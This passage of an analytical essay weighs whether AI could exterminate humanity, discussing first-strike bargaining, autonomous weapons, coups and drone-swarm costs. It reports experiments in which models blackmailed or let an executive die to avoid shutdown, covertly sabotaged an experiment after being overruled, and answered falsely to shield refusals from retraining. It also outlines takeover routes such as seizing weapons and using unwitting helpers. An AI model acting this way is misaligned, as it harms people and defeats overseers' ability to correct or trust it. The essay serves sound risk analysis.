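If trade is worth 6,000, the AI does better to strike if *p* is above 50 percent. If trade is worth 10,000, *p* must be above 83 percent. An AI that expects a peaceful and profitable future has reason to keep trading even at some risk, while one that expects to be deleted tomorrow would lose little by striking.

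Whether an AI would gain from war also depends on its strength. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, so both would do better under any settlement that gives each of them more than that. If the AI instead had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy 1 percent, it could expect about 98 percent from fighting, and people would have almost nothing to offer it. A weak AI would gain nothing from a first strike because it would lose.

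In a conflict, a side that is growing stronger usually does better to wait, and its rival has reason to strike early. An AI that keeps improving would therefore tend to postpone a fight. But developers replace their models often, so a model with goals of its own might have to act while it is still fairly weak or lose the chance.

Salib and Goldstein suggest two reasons an AI might not kill everyone. The first is comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at every task can gain by leaving some of the work to others. An AI with better things to do might pay people to look after its server farms. The second is that people could arrange to destroy valuable resources if an AI won, which would make winning less attractive. Both arguments have limits. If energy were the main thing an AI lacked, the energy that keeps people alive might be worth more to it than their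 work. A later section discusses how long an AI would need that work.

An AI that had no use for people might still leave them alone, because a system strong enough not to need them might also have no reason to fear them. Whether it killed them would then depend on how much it wanted the resources they use and whether it cared about them even slightly. Salib and Goldstein are therefore too quick to say of the most powerful systems that "We are dead either way." Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing extinction, which implies that an AI in full control would usually leave at least some people alive.

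### What models have done when people stood in their way

Researchers have tested whether existing models will harm someone who obstructs them, though no experiment can show what a future AI would want. The best-known test is Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", in which models from several companies worked as agents inside fictional firms.

In the main scenario, a model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Fortune gave DeepSeek's rate as the lowest, but Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* reported a rate of 12 percent for Meta's Llama 4.

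In another scenario, the models could let someone die. The executive in charge of shutting down the AI was trapped in a server room, where the heat and lack of oxygen would kill him. An automatic alert to the emergency services passed through the AI, which could cancel alerts for drills and false alarms but was forbidden to misuse this ability. Most of the models cancelled the alert anyway, which, as VentureBeat noted, prevented their replacement.

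Commentators disagreed about how alarming this was. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, concluded that current models had "virtually no hard red lines" in preserving themselves or achieving their goals. The software developer Simon Willison called the scenario "particularly contrived", and Anthropic itself called it "extremely contrived". The company did not think anyone would give current models such a role, and considered the combination of events even less likely than the one in the blackmail test.

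The criticism is fair about probability, since a chatbot will rarely be able to block a call to the emergency services when the one person in danger is its enemy. But an unlikely test can still reveal how a system fails, which is why engineers crash cars into concrete blocks that few drivers will ever hit. In this test, the models ignored an explicit prohibition and did not need to hate anyone to do so.

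*Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a version of the blackmail test in which GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 65 percent of runs, but in only 11 percent when the prompt gave it a suitable role to play. A settled desire to survive should not depend so heavily on a role, so blackmail in these tests may be weak evidence of lasting aims.

Anthropic's later explanation also points away from such a desire. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, with almost no examples of an AI using tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation fell back on what it had learned from human writing and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly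 chosen name instead of "Claude". Training on new stories about well-behaved AI reduced the bad behaviour. In a statement quoted in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company said the behaviour originally came from "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". The films discussed in the previous section may therefore have influenced AI models as well as people.

The same research shows why a good test score is only weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations, its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also explained the reasons for behaving well reduced the rate to about 3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved much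 more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

### Newer models in 2026

Newer models have mostly stopped failing the original tests. According to heise, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's evaluation. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports 48 new runs of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. The models clearly refused to spy, and in the blackmail scenario they either refused or ran out of space while explaining why they wouldn't do it. The paper calls for harder and less familiar scenarios because these have been public since 2025.

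In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers. In one scenario, a project leader at a fictional AI laboratory had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of these. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 intervened covertly, and only once, although several openly blocked the work without permission.

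The study also found behaviour that resembles Omohundro's prediction about protecting goals from change. Models had to judge whether another AI that had refused on ethical grounds had followed its instructions. When the prompt warned that a truthful answer would help train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent when the prompt reversed the consequence. Stricter instructions reduced the wrong-answer rate from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, largely because the model declined to answer.

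These rates do not describe ordinary use, because Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenarios until they found failures. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned that it might be in a test. But such behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. Lynch and colleagues recount that after a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a software project, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents also took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

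### From one executive to everyone

The experiments support part of the argument from instrumental goals. Some models, in some situations, will harm a person who is preventing them from achieving a goal, and will hide it. This is strong evidence against the claim that software could never have a motive to hurt people. But aiming to exterminate humanity is very different from anything the models did.

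In the server room scenario, one man was about to shut the model down and his death would prevent it, but most of the world's eight billion people pose no such threat to an AI. An AI would have to see humanity in general as an obstacle, and conclude that no milder solution would work, before it wanted everyone dead. The experimenters also supplied the goal, the threat and the means, which left the model with a single decision. An AI that set out to kill everyone would have to form the plan itself and keep to it for months or years, through updates and inspections, without being detected.

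The motives in the 2026 tests were also different. Gemini sabotaged an experiment that it thought would wrong another AI, and Claude gave false answers to protect refusals that it considered ethical. This looks more like misguided conscience than malice. An AI that deceives people for its principles is still a concern, because it has goals that people can obstruct, but most such principles would count heavily against killing everyone.

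In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment affecting its models' behaviour everywhere. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that worked against people in general without prompting, and kept doing so from one task to the next, would be more direct evidence of an aim to exterminate, but none of the experiments described here found one.

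## Who would command the weapons

To command the weapons, an AI would need much more than software that chooses what a single drone hits. Armies have used such software for decades, and it has recently become cheap.

### How much machines decide today

Armed forces divide the decision to kill between people and software in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end |
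|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | A person | A person |
| Last-mile guidance | A person | Software |
| Target recommendation | Software proposes, a person decides | Depends on the weapon |
| Full autonomy | Software | Software |

A remote pilot loses control of the drone when the enemy jams its radio link, and in Ukraine the pilots have become prime targets. Last-mile guidance deals with part of the problem by letting the pilot pick a target and having software keep the drone on it for the final stretch. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, that final stretch was until recently the only stage of an attack in which either side used machine vision on a large scale.

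Software that recommends targets can run outside the weapon. *Forget the Terminator* (Muir 2026) describes programs that sift drone video, phone intercepts and satellite images and propose whom or what to strike. Muir writes that such systems were involved in the targeting process that led to an American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed 120 children. The best-known example from Gaza is Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine in 2024 that it had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and one recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, a person made every final decision, but often without much thought.

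Fully autonomous weapons are older than most news coverage suggests. Maas and colleagues trace weapons that need no guidance after firing back to the homing torpedoes of the Second World War, and dozens of navies have for years used guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, makes a similar point in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). The Israeli Harpy drone circles until someone on the ground switches on an air-defence radar, then crashes into it. An American anti-ship missile targets the most valuable ship in a group, and once that ship is destroyed, the next missile targets the second most valuable. Even a modern anti-tank mine can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

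Killer robots already exist under the usual definition. But a mine can meet that definition, so their existence is little evidence of whether an AI could command an army.

The most disputed early case comes from Libya, where a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the government had attacked retreating troops in 2020 with combat drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that dives onto its target. The International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook entry *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage, which does not make clear which weapon did what. An operator can also fly the Kargu-2 manually. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not state for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone, though it recorded significant casualties among the retreating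 troops.

A stronger claim surfaced in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that in about mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying of a drone in this mode, "Everything it sees will be killed." The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Gerald Mako thinks it is unlikely to (*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). Officially, Ukraine fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. But in July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces in Crimea were testing AI that selects targets independently.

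The best-documented deaths occurred on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, when a Russian Molniya drone heading for a petrol station hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station and left it to find the exact target, probably propane tanks. Investigators found no antenna, but they did find an Nvidia minicomputer, a model that costs a few hundred dollars, containing images of the terrain and code that showed what the drone would attack. The drone had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

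Most of this account relies on statements by Ukrainian officials. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and sent photographs to Nvidia, which confirmed that the computers were its own. They published no picture of the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Still, the missing antennas and the contents of the computer are good evidence that nobody was steering.

Sparrow doubts that the drone was fully autonomous, because a person had chosen the petrol station and decided to attack gas tanks. In his view, the new elements were Russia's use of such a drone, the civilian deaths and the ordinary commercial chip. Whether he is right depends on whether software "selects a target" when it chooses an object at a place someone else picked, as it did here. Even activists who want a treaty say that armed forces have used drones of this kind only in select instances, according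 to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

People, not software, were in command in all of these cases. Somebody in the Russian army chose the city, the day and the petrol station. Autonomy removes people who might have refused an order or noticed that something was wrong. It also changes when an AI could take control. A drone without an antenna can't be redirected in flight, so an AI would have to tamper with it before launch. If it succeeded, nobody could call the drone back.

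### How an AI could gain command

An AI could gain command most easily if an army handed it over. Mako expects armies to face pressure to do so. If one side's swarms attack without waiting for approval, the other side will feel compelled to automate its defences, and commanders may start to regard removing human approval as a practical necessity. A software update can also expand a whole fleet's abilities within a week, much faster than armies rewrite their doctrine. Staff shortages are another reason to automate. A defence contractor told Muir that armed forces have shrunk and need automation to compensate, though the work in question was mostly summarising and analysis.

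However, Maas and colleagues argue that every military technology meets operational, organisational and cultural resistance, and that visible early failures can reduce enthusiasm for advanced systems such as swarms. The war in Ukraine has weakened this argument as it applies to cheap drones, but replacing generals is a much bigger step than replacing pilots. Any authority an army gave an AI would probably also be limited. An army might let an AI defend one stretch of front for one night. Even if it allowed more, rival armies would not put their own weapons under the same system.

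They might still come to depend on similar software. According to Muir, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each signed contracts worth up to $200 million to bring their models into American military operations. If many headquarters used the same model for analysis, a hidden flaw in it could affect all of them at once.

An AI could also influence an army without any formal authority, by giving false advice. If officers spend 20 seconds on each recommendation, the system that recommends targets has a good deal of power over who dies. But this would work only while the targets looked plausible. Soldiers would presumably question a recommendation to bomb their own capital. False advice is therefore better suited to starting or worsening a war than to killing everyone.

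If no army gave an AI command of its weapons, the AI might try to break in, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Maas and colleagues note that AI systems are prone to adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make a system fail. The unencrypted computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone suggests that makers of cheap weapons don't always protect their software well. But altering thousands of working computers would be much harder than reading one captured computer.

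Several things stand in the way of a break-in on the scale this scenario needs:

- Armed forces keep many important systems on separate networks. Stuxnet crossed such a gap, but its makers had a specific target and had to get the worm to it.
- The world's weapons come from many manufacturers and several generations of technology, so a method that worked on one would often fail on the next. Much older equipment has no computer worth taking over.
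- Most weapons need crews. Somebody has to fuel an aircraft, carry a drone to its launcher and move ammunition to the front.
- Someone usually has to fit or arm the explosive by hand. An AI that took over a warehouse of unarmed drones would have a warehouse of unarmed drones.

An AI that hacked into an armed fleet would also have to keep control of it. Engineers could cut the fleet's power, block its launch sites or refuse to reload it. An AI that controlled the weapons for only an hour could still carry out a massacre, but it would not have lasting command of them.

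Alternatively, an AI could set up a company to build its own weapons, hiring engineers and ordering parts, perhaps with money it had earned in the way Karnofsky imagines. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone is a consumer product that is widely available from resellers, even though Nvidia does not sell it in Russia. Warheads are harder to get, because governments license explosives and watch who buys them. A company that made armed drones in large numbers would also need a customer, usually a government that expected delivery. An AI might do better to run a legitimate arms firm and hide malicious code in the software it supplied, but it would then face the same problems as an intruder.

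All three routes become easier with human help, which an AI might get by persuasion, payment or blackmail. Here the number of helpers matters. Suppose each of *n* helpers has an independent probability *r* of reporting the plot. The probability that nobody does is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

Suppose, for illustration, that the plot has 300 helpers and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. It would then stay secret about 5 percent of the time. If the chance were 0.1 percent, it would stay secret about 74 percent of the time. An AI would therefore want helpers who don't know what they are helping with, such as a technician who thinks a software update is routine, because they would have nothing to report.

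Unwitting helpers would learn the AI's aim when the killing began. Someone who had taken money to open a door would have little reason to keep helping a machine that was trying to kill his family. The AI would therefore have to be able to manage with almost no human help before it revealed its aim.

Separate networks, hand-fitted warheads and the risk of an informer all depend on people with access to the weapons who can notice something wrong or refuse to go along. An army that replaced its loaders, mechanics and duty officers with machines would weaken all three obstacles at once, even if nobody meant to help a rogue AI.

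At present, an AI would find it very hard to take command of enough weapons to attempt extermination, mainly because there are many armies and they still depend on human labour. That could change quickly in a country that automated its forces, from weapons production to combat.

### When people give the order

Human rulers face few of these obstacles, because they already command the weapons. Governments killed millions of people in the twentieth century without robots, but they needed many people to take part, and some of those refused, deserted or warned the victims. A ruler with autonomous weapons would need fewer people willing to kill.

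Seizing power has also required the cooperation of soldiers and officials. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters ordered an elite unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by letting a small group use machines instead, and they describe three ways this might happen.

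A head of state could insist that military AI be loyal to one person rather than to the law. The systems would then follow orders that human soldiers might refuse. Seizing power this way might not require a fully robotic army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

Someone could also build a secret loyalty into AI systems, so that the systems behaved normally in tests but later followed that person's or group's orders. A company executive or a foreign intelligence service might do this long before the systems reached an army. Finally, a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, and use the advantage before others caught up.

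The argument depends on machines that can replace the people who now keep an army running, and machines cannot do that yet. A ruler would also have to get the robots built and deployed while courts, legislators and other officers could still object. But the scenario does not require misaligned AI. The systems could do exactly what their owner wanted, so aligning them only in the narrow sense of making them obedient would make this danger worse.

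Terrorists have neither an army nor a state's factories. As Sparrow says, the commercial chip in the Zaporizhzhia drone suggests that others could develop the same capability. A small group with such drones could carry out the kind of attack that *Slaughterbots* depicts. But to kill millions, the group would need mass production, which requires a supply chain that police could find.

None of these people would normally want everyone dead. Dictators need subjects, and perpetrators of genocide want their own group to survive. Someone who did want to end humanity would rarely control an army. Putting a human in charge therefore makes control of the weapons much more plausible, but an intent to exterminate humanity much less so. The most likely result is tyranny or mass killing well short of extinction.

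Precautions against coups also give some protection against a takeover by a rogue AI, because weapons that cannot refuse their owner would also obey anyone who successfully impersonated the owner. If a ruler put all weapons under a single office so that no general could disobey, an AI that gained control of that office's systems would command the whole force. The same could happen if the AI itself had planted the secret loyalty.

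### Escalation that nobody orders

Automated forces might also start or widen a war without any human or machine intending it. Mako compares the danger to a "flash crash", a sudden market collapse caused by trading programs reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. One side's drones might mistake a patrol for an attack and fire, and the other side's defences would respond within seconds. Both sides might have losses, and therefore reason to retaliate, before any general heard about the fighting.

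Language models could add to this danger if leaders used them for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model chose from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and it could signal one intention and then do something else.

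At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred but were rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflicts sped up when both sides found each other's threats credible, although credible threats are supposed to deter. No model ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew. Under pressure, they at most reduced the level of violence.

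These results are a good reason not to put a language model in charge of a crisis, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen in a real one. The models had only the information the game gave them, and no real population was at risk. They may also have drawn on strategy books and thrillers, much as Anthropic thinks its own models did in the blackmail tests. People playing war games escalate too, so a fair comparison would need human players in the same 21 games. No government is known to let a language model launch weapons.

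Escalation is more likely to lead to global catastrophe than to extermination. In an unintended war, each side's machines would be fighting the other side, and neither side would have reason to hunt down people in neutral countries. Surviving commanders on both sides would also want the war to stop. The worst outcomes would come from nuclear weapons. A later section covers their command systems.

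### What the rules would prevent

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Mako complains that it leaves unclear what counts as appropriate, especially when jamming has cut the link to the operator. The 2023 revision strengthened requirements for testing and review.

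Those requirements could hinder a rogue AI a little. Serious testing makes it more likely that a weapon's hidden faults are found, and a commander who must exercise judgement is one more person the AI has to deceive. The directive would hinder a ruler much less, because it is the department's own policy and the people it restrains can rewrite it.

International rules barely exist so far. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a promise to develop rules within two years. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026, and seven countries including Brazil and Austria had proposed opening them. According to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but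 the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Because the members decide by consensus, one country can block a text that nearly all the others support. The agreement leaves open whether any future rules would be binding, and some observers now want to negotiate outside the convention.

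Some experts do not want a ban and told Kramer that weapons should be required to have AI, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. They may be right that AI would make weapons more accurate, but that has no bearing on who commands them.

A binding treaty could hinder both a rogue AI and a human ruler by limiting the number of weapons that work without people. An AI would have fewer to seize, and a ruler would have to rely on soldiers who might refuse. But inspectors would struggle to enforce the treaty, because the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one can be a software update, and Mako notes that autonomous weapons may leave few operator logs or video feeds for investigators. The convention also covers only armed conflict, not riots or ordinary policing, so it might not apply to a ruler who turned drones on protesters.

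In the third case, a private company tried to set the limit. Early in 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label it challenged in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department almost immediately.

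A supplier's terms can delay a government that wants robots for an unlawful purpose, because it may have to find another firm. In this case another firm was available immediately, which suggests the obstacle is small unless several companies insist on the same terms or a legislature makes them law. The terms would not stop a rogue AI from seizing a weapon, but they could reduce the danger indirectly by keeping unreliable models out of weapons.

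The safeguards Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose include AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, audits that look for secret loyalties, and access to the most capable models for several institutions. A drone that refused an order to fire on parliament would restrain a ruler in a way that a directive does not. But a weapon that could overrule its commander is alarming if its judgement is bad or someone has tampered with it. A narrower design would let the drone refuse to attack but require human approval before any attack. This would make it harder for a ruler to use the weapon alone, or for an AI to use it without people.

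## Whether drones could kill everyone

An AI that commanded every armed drone in the world would still have to get one to each of about 8.2 billion people, including those who had hidden or fled. Whether it could do so depends on how many drones there are, how far they can travel, how often they succeed and how hard people are to find. The number of drones has grown enormously since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the other three factors have changed much less.

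The most careful study of the numbers is the 2023 chapter by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*. It mainly concerns global catastrophe, not extinction. Maas and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe at one million deaths within a few years, across several regions of the world. Killing everyone would require 8,200 times as many deaths.

Maas and colleagues base their cost comparison on figures by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He assumes that a small killer drone could cost $100, that half of the drones would succeed, and that delivering them would double the cost, so killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million, a Minuteman III missile with three warheads about $48.5 million, and a North Korean warhead between $18 million and $53 million. Maas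 and colleagues infer that drone swarms would be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "although not dramatically so".

The comparison understates the cost of nuclear weapons. The American prices are for one additional weapon, bought by a state that paid for its reactors, enrichment plants and tests long ago. Maas and colleagues partly account for this when they note that swarms might be easier to acquire because their makers would not need fissile material.

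Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by Janes, a defence information company, that buyers worldwide would acquire more than 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. The civilian market was much larger, with about five million consumer drones sold in 2020 and a forecast of 9.6 million for 2030. Maas and colleagues accept that a global catastrophe could become possible if all the commercial supply chains switched to weapons. But they took the small size of the military market as a sign that nobody would acquire enough autonomous weapons to cause one in the next decade or so.

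They conclude that swarms are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future unless political, economic or technological conditions change. They quote the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks a swarm could do as much damage as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not as much as most other major nuclear weapons. Armies would therefore probably add swarms to their arsenals without giving up nuclear weapons.

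### What has changed since then

Economic conditions have changed. Most of the new drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by video feed and usually crashes into the target.

| Country | Number of drones | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024, at least 4 million in 2025 | Annual output |
| Ukraine | 10 million a year by July 2026 | Annual output, according to the president |
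| Russia | 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026 | A plan, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
| Russia | 110,000 long-range drones in 2026 | A plan, according to Ukrainian intelligence |
| China | 3.29 million at the end of 2025 | Registered drones, not annual output |

The earlier Ukrainian figures come from Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, whose forecast proved too low. By July, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was claiming ten million a year and promising twenty million (President of Ukraine, *Our Ultimate Goal Is Not Russia without Gasoline, but Ukraine without Russia*, 2026). In November, RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* put the year's output of FPV drones alone at eight to nine million.

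The Russian plan also includes 7.8 million warheads, according to a post by Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, cited in Romanenko's *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (2026). The long-range figure is from Litnarovych's *Russia Could Soon Produce 500 Shahed and Jet Drones Daily*. Ukraine has reasons to exaggerate both its own output and Russia's, but the European Union's defence commissioner gave a similar range for Russia, seven to nine million drones used in 2026, in RBC-Ukraine's *Up to 9 million drones*.

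China's drone output is harder to measure. The People's Government of Hunan Province's *China's Registered UAVs Jump 51 Pct in 2025* (2026) gives the number of registered drones, and Seetao's *Drone production surges by 37.3%, leading a new wave in the industry* (2026) gives the growth in civilian output but no total. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) lists the output of phones, industrial robots and 3D printers, but not of drones. Phone output may be the best guide to how many drones Chinese industry could make, because a small drone contains many of the same parts, including a camera, a battery and a processor. China made 1.54 billion phones in 2025.

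The argument about production is therefore much weaker now. Ukraine makes 2,000 drones in less than two hours. Janes was probably counting large aircraft that return to base, so the comparison is a little unfair, but cheap exploding drones are the relevant kind here.

The doubts about cost have proved more accurate. A critic replying to Aguirre's essay *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* pointed out that three years had passed since *Slaughterbots*, despite claims that such weapons were cheap and feasible. Nine years after the film, the drones used in Ukraine are mostly much larger than the palm-sized ones it showed. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia costs a few hundred dollars, so it alone would exceed Aguirre's budget for a whole drone.

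### What it would cost to kill everyone

Let *s* be the share of drones that kill someone and *c* the price of each drone. With one death per successful drone, and delivery doubling the cost,

drones needed = deaths ÷ *s*

total cost = 2*c* × deaths ÷ *s*

On Aguirre's assumptions, killing 8.2 billion people would take 16.4 billion drones costing about $3.3 trillion, roughly a sixth of China's economic output in 2025. No government would spend that much on such a weapon in peacetime, but a large economy could afford it, so the scenario would be plausible if cost were the only obstacle.

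The assumption that half of the drones succeed is much more doubtful. Ukrainian figures allow a rough check. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) attributes 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones. In *Please Let More Determination and More Decisions for Air Defense* (President of Ukraine, 2026), Zelenskyy puts Russian losses at about 30,000 soldiers a month, though he says Ukraine "destroys" them, which leaves unclear how many die. These figures imply that FPV drones kill or wound about 18,000 soldiers a month. At ten million drones a year, Ukraine makes about 830,000 a month, or 46 for each soldier killed or wounded by one.

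According to UNN's *RF plans to produce over 7.3 million strike drones in 2026*, Ukrainian forces struck more than 160,000 targets in April 2026. If drones made all of these strikes, and Ukraine used drones about as fast as it made them, it used about five drones for each target struck. Many of the targets were presumably vehicles, guns and buildings.

Neither ratio is a measured hit rate, because some drones only observe or carry supplies and others are still in storage. Soldiers also know that drones are hunting them, while civilians attacked without warning would be much easier to kill. One in 46 is therefore probably too low for a surprise attack, but half looks far too high for a long campaign against people who are expecting it.

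| Share of drones that kill someone | Drones for a million deaths | Drones for 8.2 billion deaths | Cost of killing everyone, at $200 a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent, as Aguirre assumes | 2 million | 16.4 billion | $3.3 trillion |
| 5 percent, if defenders stop nine in ten and half of the rest succeed | 20 million | 164 billion | $33 trillion |
| About 2 percent, the rough Ukrainian ratio | 46 million | 380 billion | $76 trillion |

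Ukraine and Russia together are on course to make about 17 million drones in 2026. At that rate, making enough to kill a million people would take six weeks on Aguirre's assumption, or a little under three years on the Ukrainian ratio. Making enough to kill everyone would take about 950 years or 22,000 years, respectively.

### What the calculation leaves out

Doubling the price is a very crude allowance for delivery. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Alexey Turchin estimates that small battery-powered drones can fly for about ten minutes, enough for one or two kilometres, so something else would have to carry them close to their victims. He estimates that a billion 100-gram drones would weigh 100,000 tonnes and thinks only large cargo ships could deliver them. The full 16.4 billion would weigh more than 1.6 million tonnes, and after being unloaded they would still have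 to reach every inland village.

Long-range drones avoid this problem, but they are bigger, more expensive and much rarer. They make up less than 2 percent of the drones that Russia plans to build in 2026. Batteries are improving, and *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) describes Chinese efforts to store more energy in the same weight, which would let a drone fly farther or carry more. Turchin also considers solar-powered drones, which could stay active for a long time by recharging in the sun, but he expects such a drone to cover only about ten kilometres a day and to be unable to cross an ocean.

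Operators would be another bottleneck if people had to supervise the drones. Hosford reports that a Chinese state company, CETC, claims one person can control a swarm of 96. At that ratio, 16.4 billion drones would need 171 million operators, so the drones would have to be almost fully autonomous. CETC's engineers also claim that their drones can finish a mission without a signal, which would make jamming much less useful as a defence.

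Weather would ground many small drones for days at a time, but walls are more reliable protection. A drone that can hit a person in the street may not be able to reach someone in an upstairs flat with the shutters closed, let alone in a cellar. Civilians sheltered under the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol for about two months during the 2022 siege, so Turchin is too pessimistic in thinking that people could not survive in their basements for more than a few days. He is right, though, that few people have supplies for a long stay.

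Defenders can also shoot drones down. Zelenskyy says that Ukrainian interceptor drones now destroy at least 90 percent of Shaheds, the Iranian-designed long-range drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Ukraine reported downing 3,500 drones in May 2026, according to *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). But Russia has adapted by using faster jet-powered drones, and the same article says Syrskyi expected it to double their share of its strikes to 50 percent. *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence sees Russia's order of more than 100,000 drones this year as a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences. Russia is also deploying four more regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries against Ukrainian drones.

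These results don't transfer easily to palm-sized drones. A Shahed is large and flies for hours to its target, which gives defenders time to find it. One Ukrainian charity buys interceptors for just under $2,000 each (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). That is a low price for stopping a Shahed, but interceptors for all 16.4 billion of the $100 drones would cost about $33 trillion. Against very cheap drones, people would have to rely mostly on walls, nets and staying out of sight. Most countries also have nothing like Ukraine's defences.

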